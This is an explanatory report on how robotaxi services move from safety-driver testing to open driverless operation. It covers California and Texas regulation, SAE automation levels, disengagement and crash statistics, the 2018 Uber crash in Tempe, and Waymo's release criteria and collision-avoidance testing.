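# How robotaxis moved from safety drivers to open driverless service

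## What a robotaxi is, and the stages of a rollout

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software. A passenger books it through an app and rides with nobody at the wheel, while company staff can help remotely if the car gets stuck. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the American market. Its rivals include Amazon's Zoox and the carmaker Tesla. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, competed with Waymo in San Francisco until late 2023. The Chinese internet company Baidu runs a service in China called Apollo Go.

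Companies usually start with a trained safety driver behind the wheel. They then remove the driver within a limited area, and later expand the area, the hours and the number of riders.

Waymo adapts existing car models, while Zoox built its robotaxi from the ground up. Zoox's car has no steering wheel or accelerator pedal, and its seats face each other, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). This design complicates testing because a safety driver would have no wheel to take over. In Los Angeles County, Zoox tested with adapted Toyota SUVs, which it does not intend to use for riders.

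### How the software drives

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to define driving to regulate software that does it. Its *Express Terms* (2026), a late draft of the rules the state adopted that April, uses the engineering term "dynamic driving task". The term covers steering, braking and accelerating, watching the road, recognising objects and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights or horn. It excludes choosing the destination, so a passenger who enters an address is not driving.

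Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply data about the surroundings many times a second. Software identifies objects in the data, such as cyclists and parked vans, tracks them, and predicts where each will be over the next few seconds. If a van has stopped in the lane with its hazard lights on and a cyclist is coming up behind it, the software has to estimate whether the van will stay put and whether the cyclist will swing out to pass. It then picks a path and a speed that leave room for both, sends commands to the steering and brakes, and repeats the process with new data.

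Prediction is hard partly because road users react to each other as well as to the robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that before a Cruise crash in October 2023, the software had predicted paths for a pedestrian and a neighbouring car that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility.

Other situations are merely confusing, such as a police officer waving traffic the wrong way down a one-way street to get around a burst water main. The car stops and its software sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks through the cameras and confirms the detour or supplies a new route. The software still steers and brakes. The California DMV distinguishes this remote assistance from remote driving, in which a licensed person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time. Distance matters less for giving advice than for steering.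 Koopman places Cruise's assistance centre in Arizona, perhaps 700 to 800 miles from the San Francisco streets where the cars drove. A separate crew in the city recovered disabled vehicles.

### Level 4 and its limits

Engineers class a robotaxi of this kind as "Level 4". The term comes from a six-level scale, 0 to 5, in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a human constantly watches the road. At Level 3, it performs the whole driving task, but a human must take over on request. At Level 4, it must also handle its own failures, though only under limited conditions, and Level 5 removes those limits. A Level 3 feature used on a jammed freeway can prompt the driver to take over when the jam clears, but a Level 4 taxi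 can't rely on a human to take over because its only occupant may be a passenger asleep in the back seat.

The standard assigns a level to whichever driving feature is switched on, so the same car can operate at different levels on one trip. The level depends on the roles the designers intended for the human and the software, regardless of what either does in practice. "Level 4" therefore describes how responsibility is divided between them, and a company can apply the label to a car that drives badly.

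The operational design domain is the set of limited conditions in which engineers intend the system to drive, defined by roads, area, hours, speeds and weather. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* offers two examples, a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one particular neighbourhood in good weather. A domain is of little use unless the software can detect when the car is about to leave it. If the domain excludes flooded roads, for example, the car still has to recognise one in the dark and stop before reaching it. In May 2026 floodwater washed a Waymo car off a road in San Antonio, and Waymo recalled vehicles afterwards, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

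Before a company trusts the software that far, it puts a safety driver in the driver's seat, a trained person who watches the road and can take over at once. If the car drifts towards a lane that a road crew has coned off, the safety driver steers away. A safety monitor is an employee, often in the front passenger seat, who can stop the car but lacks a driver's full controls. Faced with the same cones, the monitor can stop the car, but an inattentive driver behind might hit it. Strictly, driverless operation means driving on public roads with no company employee in the car, which Waymo calls "rider-only". People often date Tesla's "driverless" service from its mid-2025 launch in Austin, but those cars had monitors on board.

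With nobody on board to take over, the car must be able to stop safely when it cannot or should not continue. The standard calls this stable stop a minimal risk condition. A car that loses a sensor, pulls onto a wide shoulder and switches on its hazard lights has clearly reached one. A stop in a live traffic lane is harder to classify. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that if the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best available outcome, because no driver could reach the shoulder. By the same argument, if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car has to stop in the lane, the automated system has failed, because the rest of the vehicle could have reached the shoulder.

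That article proposes separating the stop a system can attain from the stop one should expect of it. Otherwise the definition of Level 4 becomes circular, because any software that reliably halts the car, wherever it is, would count as reaching its minimal risk condition. The argument seems right, and it matters in practice because a stopped robotaxi can block a fire engine or a bus. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority complained to the state about unplanned stops that had obstructed traffic for minutes to hours, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Trying to reach a minimal risk condition can also be dangerous. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over to reach one.

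### The usual ladder

A rollout normally begins with supervised testing, in which every car has a safety driver and no outside passengers. The company then sends cars out with nobody at the wheel, either empty or carrying only employees. Next it invites outside riders, often friends and family or people from a waiting list. After that, it opens the service to the paying public and then expands to larger areas, longer hours, freeways and new cities.

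Nuro, which develops driving software and is preparing a service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, was partway through these stages in 2026. It began testing with safety drivers in December 2025, and in April selected Uber employees started taking trial rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, as Future Transport News reported. Nuro received its California permit for driverless testing in May, according to *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, a Road to Autonomy newsletter. The stages can therefore overlap, since Nuro was carrying riders before it had permission to remove the safety drivers.

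Companies also return to earlier stages when they enter a new city. Zoox had carried the public in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025, but when it opened in Santa Monica in November 2026, it admitted only employees and their friends and families, and put off the public waiting list until 2027. This caution makes sense if a new city has junctions, signs or driving habits that the earlier ones did not. It also lets the company find problems while carrying riders who are unlikely to complain to the press.

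California's permits separate the stages of a rollout. *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a page of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), describes "pilot" programmes, in which companies may carry passengers but not charge them, and "deployment" programmes, in which they may charge fares. Each type has separate programmes for cars with and without a safety driver. A company can therefore have permission to charge for rides with a safety driver while it is still giving free rides without one.

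### What a company can widen separately

That combination is possible because a company can separately change how much supervision the car has, where it drives, at what hours and in what weather, who may ride, whether riders pay, and how many cars are out at once. The word "stage" can refer to any of these.

A robotaxi service can be at different stages on different roads, as Waymo's was in San Francisco from 11 November 2026. That day, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) states that the restriction covered the company's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that driverless rides continued on ordinary streets, and that Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained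 specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo responded to earlier disputes by citing its safety record, including a claimed 95 percent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. That figure is an average over all driverless miles, so it is weak evidence about freeway work zones, which make up a small fraction of those miles.

Fleet size can also change on its own. In August 2023, after a run of incidents in San Francisco, Cruise agreed with the DMV to halve its fleet. The state's 2026 rules made such restrictions a formal power. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, regulators can cut the fleet, the operating domain or the hours, and can order a test driver or support staff back into the car. Tesla's fleet in Texas, by contrast, grew from 42 registered autonomous vehicles in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November, as Texas Public Radio found in the state's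 tracker. A fleet 35 times as large encounters rare hazards far more often, even if the software and the map stay the same.

The area where a company may drive is often much larger than the area where anyone can book a ride. When the DMV approved a large extension of Waymo's California territory in November 2025, Waymo named San Diego as its next stop but gave no timetable for the rest, CBS News reported. Some places within a served area can also be off limits to riders. Waymo added Torrance, El Segundo and Manhattan Beach to its 210 square miles of Los Angeles a year later, but riders still could not travel to or from the city's main airport, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*.

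This makes it hard to say when driverless service began in a city, or how many cities have it. The Los Angeles Times dates Waymo's driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022, while WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), citing NBC News, dates them from 2024. Most likely, one counts from the first riders and the other from the opening to everyone. Counts of cities also differ. In November 2026 Potter counted 15 metropolitan areas, while Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 operating areas, five of which had freeway service before the pause.

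### Who decides

In the United States, the company first decides, based on its own evidence, when to propose removing the safety driver. The next steps depend heavily on the state. Texas has allowed autonomous vehicles since 2017, and in 2026 it began requiring companies to register and to draw up emergency plans with local police. Kara Kockelman, a civil engineer at the University of Texas, told Texas Public Radio that permissive rules helped draw Waymo and Tesla to Austin.

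California splits the decision between two agencies. The DMV decides whether the vehicle may drive on public roads, with or without a person at the wheel. A company that wants to carry passengers must then apply to the CPUC, which also licenses limousine operators. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling from September, describes this sequence. The DMV approved Waymo's larger territory on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's application to the CPUC, and the CPUC (2026) issued its letter on that application almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026. Cities have much less say. Some officials in San Diego objected to Waymo's arrival and asked the state for more authority over when and where the cars may operate.

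Tesla's Bay Area service keeps a human in the driver's seat and runs on a charter-party carrier permit, the kind a limousine company holds (Electrek, 2026). A CPUC official said in March 2026 that Tesla was not operating an autonomous vehicle service there, regardless of the name on the app. Under this permit, Tesla does not have to file the safety reports required of Waymo and Zoox.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, regulates vehicles as products. It can order a recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update, but it does not license drivers, human or automated. It does not normally approve cars before sale either. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the agency checks afterwards. When Tesla put its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, into service in Austin in September 2026, NHTSA opened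 an inquiry into how Tesla had certified it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. Zoox had obtained a federal exemption that summer for its own car without a steering wheel. The exemption opened the way to paid rides in Las Vegas, but Zoox still carried passengers free in San Francisco, where it had no California deployment permit.

Apollo Go operates under Chinese authorities and outside this whole arrangement. For the four American operators, the main dates are these.

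| Operator | With staff in the car | Driverless rides for the public | Status in late 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Permit for paid rides in California, February 2022 | Phoenix first; San Francisco from 2022; Los Angeles from 2024 | Serving about 15 cities; freeway rides paused nationwide | CPUC, CBS News, Los Angeles Times, Potter |
| Cruise | Permit for paid rides in California, February 2022 | Permit to charge fares, 2 June 2022 | Service closed | CPUC, California Assembly Transportation Committee |
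| Tesla | Austin, mid-2025, with safety monitors | Texas, after the monitored start in Austin | Driverless in Texas and Florida; a driver at the wheel in the Bay Area | Texas Public Radio, Electrek |
| Zoox | Tests in adapted SUVs | Las Vegas and San Francisco, 2025 | Public rides in both cities; employees and guests in Santa Monica | Los Angeles Times |

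## Testing with a safety driver, and what supervised miles can prove

A safety driver makes early testing on public roads tolerable, but also makes the results harder to interpret. If the car drifts towards a parked van and the safety driver steers away, there is no crash, and nobody can be certain whether the software would have corrected itself a moment later. Much of what a company learns at this stage therefore comes from takeovers, when the safety driver switches the software off and drives. Engineers and regulators call these "disengagements".

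*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo uses takeovers by safety drivers to improve its software. Engineers analyse each takeover and simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. When a simulation reveals a weakness, they use it to develop and test a change to the software. They also add the takeover to a library of scenarios for testing later versions. A cyclist riding the wrong way out of an alley may appear only once in months of driving, but Waymo can then test every new release on that scenario. These replays are more realistic than invented scenes because everything up to the takeover really happened.

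### Waymo's 6.1 million miles in Arizona

The same paper, written by Waymo staff, gives the results for 2019, when Waymo's Chrysler minivans drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in the suburbs east of Phoenix. They drove at all hours on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, but not in heavy rain or dust storms. The paper also covers 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020, a period extended to include the only driverless collision.

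The crash totals include every contact between the car and anything else, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a parked minivan. Police crash records leave out most events that small, so the totals aren't directly comparable with police figures for human drivers.

To find the contacts that safety drivers had prevented, Waymo's engineers started each replay from the car's position, speed and sensor recordings just before the driver took over. They let the software version the car had used that day drive on for a few seconds in simulation, then checked whether its path overlapped with anyone else's recorded path.

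Before counting an overlap between vehicles in the replay as a crash, the engineers checked whether the other driver would have avoided it. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, and the safety driver, seeing that the pedestrian is staying put, takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never has to brake. In the replay, the minivan slows, and the car behind follows its recorded path straight through it. In such cases, the engineers replaced the recorded path with a model of how people brake or swerve, including their reaction time. If the two vehicles still touched, the engineers estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

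This produced 47 contacts. Twenty had actually happened, but in two of those the safety driver had softened the impact, so the paper counts the worse simulated version instead. It sorts the resulting 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts by expected injuries.

| Expected severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| At least a 10 percent chance of minor injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
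| The same injury class, with an airbag deployed in either vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| More serious injury | 0 | 0 |

The actual and simulated contacts were of different kinds. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, usually at less than 6 mph. Half of the simulated contacts were angled collisions, in which one vehicle crosses or turns into another's path, but only one angled collision actually happened. In the paper's national figures for human drivers on similar roads, rear-end collisions make up 34 percent of crashes but 5 percent of fatal ones, while angled collisions make up about a quarter of both. Counting only actual contacts would therefore have made the software look safer than it was, because safety drivers had prevented most of the angled collisions, the more dangerous kind.

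In the worst case, an oncoming driver turned left across the minivan's path. The simulated car braked hard and lost 12 mph before the impact, which came close to the next severity class. Schwall and colleagues note that another road user broke a rule or made an error in all eight airbag-level events. That matters for fault, but it doesn't show whether a good driver would have avoided the crash. In the five events that were simulated, safety drivers had avoided the crash or made it less severe. But they were picked for their driving records and had nothing to do but watch the road, so an ordinary driver might not have done the same.

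The simulated results depend on the models of human behaviour. In one replay, the minivan stops for a wrong-way driver at night and the other car hits it at 29 mph, because the engineers assumed that such an impaired or tired driver would not swerve. Their models gave a single response to each situation, although real people vary. A distracted driver might have hit the minivan in a replay that ended without a collision. The models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the count. The paper concludes that 6.1 million miles were enough to reveal moderate or large differences in the rate of minor contacts, but too few to establish meaningful rates for serious ones.

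### Why takeover counts compare companies badly

More than 99.9 percent of the takeovers in the Arizona study led to no contact in simulation. Twenty-seven led to a collision in simulation but not on the road, so there must have been at least 27,000 takeovers in all, or an average of at least one every 226 miles. Many presumably had ordinary causes, such as the end of a shift or a blocked street that the safety driver preferred to handle by hand.

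California made companies report disengagements every year from 2014. The reports can be used to calculate each company's miles driven per takeover, but California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), which announced the figures for the year to November 2025, warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

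A company that told its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt would look worse in the reports than one that told them to wait, though its testing was probably safer. A company would also look worse if it tested in central San Francisco rather than on wide suburban roads. The reports left out driving under deployment permits, so a company's most mature operation might not appear in them. The definition of a disengagement was also unclear. Schwall and colleagues took California's definition to cover only certain safety-relevant takeovers, but the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine ones.

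The 2026 rules abolished disengagement reports. Companies had argued that disengagements were the least connected to safety of the measures under discussion, and the California DMV agreed. Its *Order to Adopt* instead requires companies testing with safety drivers to file monthly reports of every takeover in response to a "system failure", meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must give the time, place and cause, and they can't leave out a failure just because a simulation predicted no crash. Companies running driverless tests must report cars that become immobilised. Both groups must also report mileage and hard braking. The new reporting duties began 120 days after the rules took effect.

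This should remove a lot of noise, but the company now has to judge what counts as a malfunction. Suppose nothing has broken, but the software misjudges a gap and edges towards a cyclist until the safety driver steers away. The rule covers "degraded" performance and lists the actions of other road users among the possible causes, so the DMV may well intend companies to report this. A company that reads "malfunction" narrowly could leave it out, along with other misjudgements that matter a great deal for driverless service.

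Hard braking is easier to define. It means a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. But a car that fails to recognise a hazard may not brake for it, leaving no braking event to report.

### How many miles would be enough

Counting crashes avoids the problem of interpreting takeovers, but serious crashes are so rare that a record without one proves little until it covers very many miles.

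Suppose a car has the same small chance *r* of some event, such as an injury crash, in every mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or about e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound on *r* is the rate at which the car would have only a 5 percent chance of driving *n* miles without an event. Setting e<sup>−*rn*</sup> to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

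| Miles without the event | Highest rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 60 per million miles |
| 1 million | 3 per million miles |
| 6.1 million | 49 per 100 million miles |
| 275 million | 1.09 per 100 million miles |

The first row matters because California now requires most companies to drive 50,000 miles with safety drivers before they can test without one, according to *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. An average American takes about four years to drive that far. Driving 50,000 miles without an event rules out only rates above 60 per million miles, which for that driver would be about one event every 16 months. A car that crashed once every 50,000 miles on average would still have a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without a crash.

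The last row comes from the best-known calculation in the field, published in 2016 in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. All companies together reported 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, and at that rate it would take 30 years.

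Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance. A single death along the way would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 percent, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the estimate requires data from nearly a hundred deaths.

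A hundred cars would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, accepted the arithmetic but questioned the assumption of only a hundred cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, the same distance would take 14 years. That is right, and it matters for large driverless fleets. It helps much less at this stage, because every car needs a safety driver and a fleet that size would expose the public to the risk the test is meant to measure.

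*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes a more technical objection to estimates in the billions of miles by RAND, Volvo and the driving-technology company Mobileye. These estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when a fleet has had only a handful of fatal crashes. The objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, because Kalra and Paddock derived it from the binomial distribution, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

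The assumptions behind the rule of three seem to me the bigger difficulty in practice, because real testing breaks all of them.

The rule assumes that events are independent, but one fault can make every car in a fleet misread the same new traffic signal, causing many failures at once. It also assumes that the software doesn't change, though testing is meant to improve it. The Arizona results describe the 2019 software, and strictly speaking every release restarts the count. The roads must stay the same too, so miles on dry streets with a 45 mph limit can't be used to bound the failure rate on freeways or in heavy rain. Finally, a supervised mile without a crash reflects the combined performance of the software and the safety driver.

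Companies can partly make up for the shortage of serious crashes by studying minor ones, which are far more common. Schwall and colleagues suggest that minor contacts may help engineers understand the risk of severe crashes if they consider the geometry of each collision. The geometry matters because, in the national figures they cite, vehicles striking pedestrians or cyclists account for 2 percent of crashes on comparable roads but 33 percent of fatal ones. A company could halve its rear-end bumps and still learn almost nothing about whether its cars will stop for a pedestrian crossing at night.

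### When the safety driver stops watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents.

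The modified Volvo was on its second lap of a fixed test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never correctly predicted her path. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

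With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. By then it could no longer avoid one within the braking limits Uber had set, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. Uber relied on the safety driver for that, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it, so she was looking away for nearly all the time the sensors were tracking Herzberg. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

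The Volvo had factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, which gave the remaining person more to do and left nobody to notice if she stopped watching the road. A camera recorded her throughout the trip, and managers could have used such recordings to check on safety drivers, but the NTSB found that they rarely did.

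The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its safety drivers as contributing factors, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The emphasis on the safety driver is fair but incomplete, because Uber had made her attention the only remaining protection and seldom checked whether she was watching the road.

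After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car, began monitoring safety drivers' attention in real time and made Volvo's emergency braking available again. Fortune reported that Uber also told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Replaying a known failure is a good way to check a repair, but it offers less reassurance about situations the designers haven't thought of.

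The NTSB described the safety driver's long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. Psychologists had known about the underlying problem for decades. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps, and found that they missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had volunteers monitor an automated system while doing other tasks in a flight simulation. Those whose system's reliability stayed constant caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system's reliability varied. These were laboratory studies, but Uber's safety driver faced similar conditions on her night shift, since the route was repetitive and she seldom had to intervene.

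To keep the safety drivers in the Arizona study alert, Waymo trained them about fatigue, set strict rules on phone use, and continually monitored them for drowsiness. But better software makes their job harder because emergencies become rarer. If a safety driver covers 100 miles a shift and must take over in an emergency once every 10,000 miles, that happens about once every 100 shifts. At once every 100,000 miles, it happens about once every 1,000 shifts, or some four years of full-time work.

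## Deciding that the driver can be removed

Supervised miles can't show how often a car would seriously injure someone with nobody at the wheel, so the company has to predict that risk from several kinds of evidence and decide whether it is low enough. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, mentioned mileage targets, scenario coverage, certification tests and comparisons with human drivers. The study found no universal criterion, and engineering judgement remained part of the decision.

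People also mean different things by "safe", as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out. The car industry has settled on "absence of unreasonable risk", and its main standard on the subject defines a risk as unreasonable if society considers it morally unacceptable. A company has to turn that definition into numbers before it can test anything, and Waymo has published several papers on how it does this.

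### From hazard analysis to sign-off

Waymo (2020) first described the whole procedure in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. By September 2020, its cars had driven over 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of those were driverless. Even if no events had occurred in those driverless miles, the rule of three would rule out only rates above about 40 events per million miles, so Waymo had to rely mostly on predictions.

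The procedure begins with hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways the car could cause harm and design against them. They can start from a bad outcome, such as a loss of braking, and work back to its causes, or start from a failed part and work forward to its effects. They can also look for dangerous interactions between parts that all work as intended. For example, a person assisting the car remotely may send an answer that is right when sent but wrong by the time the car acts on it.

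This analysis shapes the hardware. In an ordinary car, the driver can still press the pedal or turn the wheel if the power assistance fails. A driverless car has nobody to do that, so Waymo specifies duplicate braking and steering actuators, plus a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails.

Engineers then run tests of routine driving and emergency scenarios on closed courses and in simulation. They take the scenarios from recordings of public driving, stage them on a test track or build them entirely in software.

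They then run "simulated deployments" to estimate how the system would perform without a driver in the chosen area. One method runs the new software on old recordings and can cover millions of miles a day. The other replays takeovers from supervised driving, as Schwall and colleagues did in Arizona, and is slower but more credible.

Both produce predicted collision rates at each level of severity, which Waymo compares with human drivers' rates in similar conditions. It gives the most weight to severe collisions, including those that would injure pedestrians or cyclists. It also counts trips the car would fail to complete and traffic rules the car would break.

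Waymo chose to compare its software with a normally safe human driver, though it conceded that crash data rarely match the exact roads and conditions in which a robotaxi will operate. It rejected simpler benchmarks. Passing a driving test would be too low a bar because the test covers only basic skills in normal traffic. Never being drunk or drowsy would also not be enough, because software can still drive badly.

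The cybersecurity review covers threats ranging from a remote attack on the whole fleet to tampering with a single car. Waymo also checks that it can run the service, including remote assistance, incident response plans and coordination with police and fire crews. Engineers on call day and night can take some or all of the cars off the road.

The last step is approval by the Waymo Safety Board, a group of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams. If the evidence is insufficient, Waymo delays the launch. Removing the safety driver gets the most detailed review, and the company starts with a small area and few trips. New software, a new vehicle or a much larger area requires a new decision.

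### Twelve criteria for a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo employees, sets out twelve criteria that the company applies to each release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
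| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance against a model human driver in conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving, including delays to other vehicles |
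| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and in predicted driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, ranked by the worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Progress in resolving every known risk above "very low" |
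| Field safety | Monitoring of the live service, with the power to suspend it |

Some of these criteria measure driving, while others measure whether staff have finished a task, such as analysing every hazard on a list. Finishing the list is useful, but the list can't include hazards the engineers didn't think of. The high-severity criterion partly addresses this by tracking how often new kinds of dangerous scenario appear. If engineers still find a new kind every week, they have probably missed many more.

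The impeded-progress criterion covers the stopped cars that angered San Francisco's transport officials. Its targets depend on the planned size of the service. A rate of stranding that is barely noticeable with 20 cars could mean a blocked street every day with 1,000.

The person responsible for each test method reports on the new software. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides whether to release the software. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

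Approval usually comes with limits. The board can exclude conditions such as dense fog, release the software to a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. A mileage cap limits the damage if a prediction is wrong. If Waymo predicts one serious crash per 10 million miles but the true rate is ten times higher, the fleet would have about ten serious crashes over that distance. A cap of 500,000 miles would reduce the expected number to 0.5 and give engineers a chance to notice less serious crashes first.

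### The collision-avoidance test

Waymo has explained the fourth criterion more fully than the others. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated test in which another road user does something surprising and the car must react urgently. Engineers put a model of a human driver in the same conflict and compare the outcomes.

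The model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger when it begins. Its response time is based on data from real drivers and depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear. It responds faster to someone who bursts out from behind a truck than to a car that drifts slowly over a lane line. Engineers calculate the outcomes of braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keep the best one, which gives the model an advantage no human driver has.

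No real driver is always as attentive as the model, since everyone sometimes glances away to adjust a control or reach for something. In earlier research, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes and substituted the model for the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. This reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent. The model is therefore a more demanding standard than the average driver, at least in this kind of conflict.

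Kusano and colleagues give no response times, so the figures in this example are illustrative. A car is travelling at 30 mph, the highest speed limit in Waymo's first driverless area in San Francisco. A person steps out from behind a double-parked truck 22 metres ahead, and the car has no room to swerve. The car travels 13.4 metres per second until it brakes, then slows at 7 metres per second squared and stops in another 12.8 metres. Its total stopping distance in metres is therefore 13.4*t* + 12.8, where *t* is the response time in seconds.

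| Driver | Response time | Distance covered before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software A | 0.6 seconds | 8.0 metres | Stops 1.1 metres short |
| Model human | 1.0 second | 13.4 metres | Hits the person at 17 mph |
| Software B | 1.2 seconds | 16.1 metres | Hits the person at 22 mph |

Software A does better than the model human. Software B does worse, but it would tie with the model human on the test's first measure, which counts collisions of any severity. The second measure counts collisions likely to cause serious injury. A collision with an adult pedestrian counts if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 10 percent. Software B would lose on this measure only if the injury model put its 22 mph impact above that threshold and the model human's 17 mph impact below it. The threshold for a child is 1.5 percent, because a car is more likely to strike a child with its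 lower front end and the injury model doesn't account for age. The threshold for a collision between vehicles is 5 percent.

The result depends heavily on the response time Waymo gives the model human. With 1.3 seconds instead of 1.0, the model human would hit the person at 24 mph, and Software B would become the better driver. Waymo uses a model human that responds faster in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles, because people outside a car are more easily hurt.

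Waymo sorts scenarios into groups, such as vehicles cutting across the car's path, and the software must do at least as well as the model within each group on both measures. It must also do so across all conflicts with vehicles and, separately, across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so good results with cars can't make up for bad results with pedestrians. Within a group, however, a good result in one scenario can make up for a bad result in another.

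Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo tested its software on more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the software passed. Engineers had started with the scenario library for Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where Waymo already ran a driverless service, and looked for ways the new areas differed. Waymo's cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Crowds of more than 20 people were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in the suburbs. The engineers added scenes in which someone breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a delivery truck. They also repeated the entire evaluation in simulated light fog.

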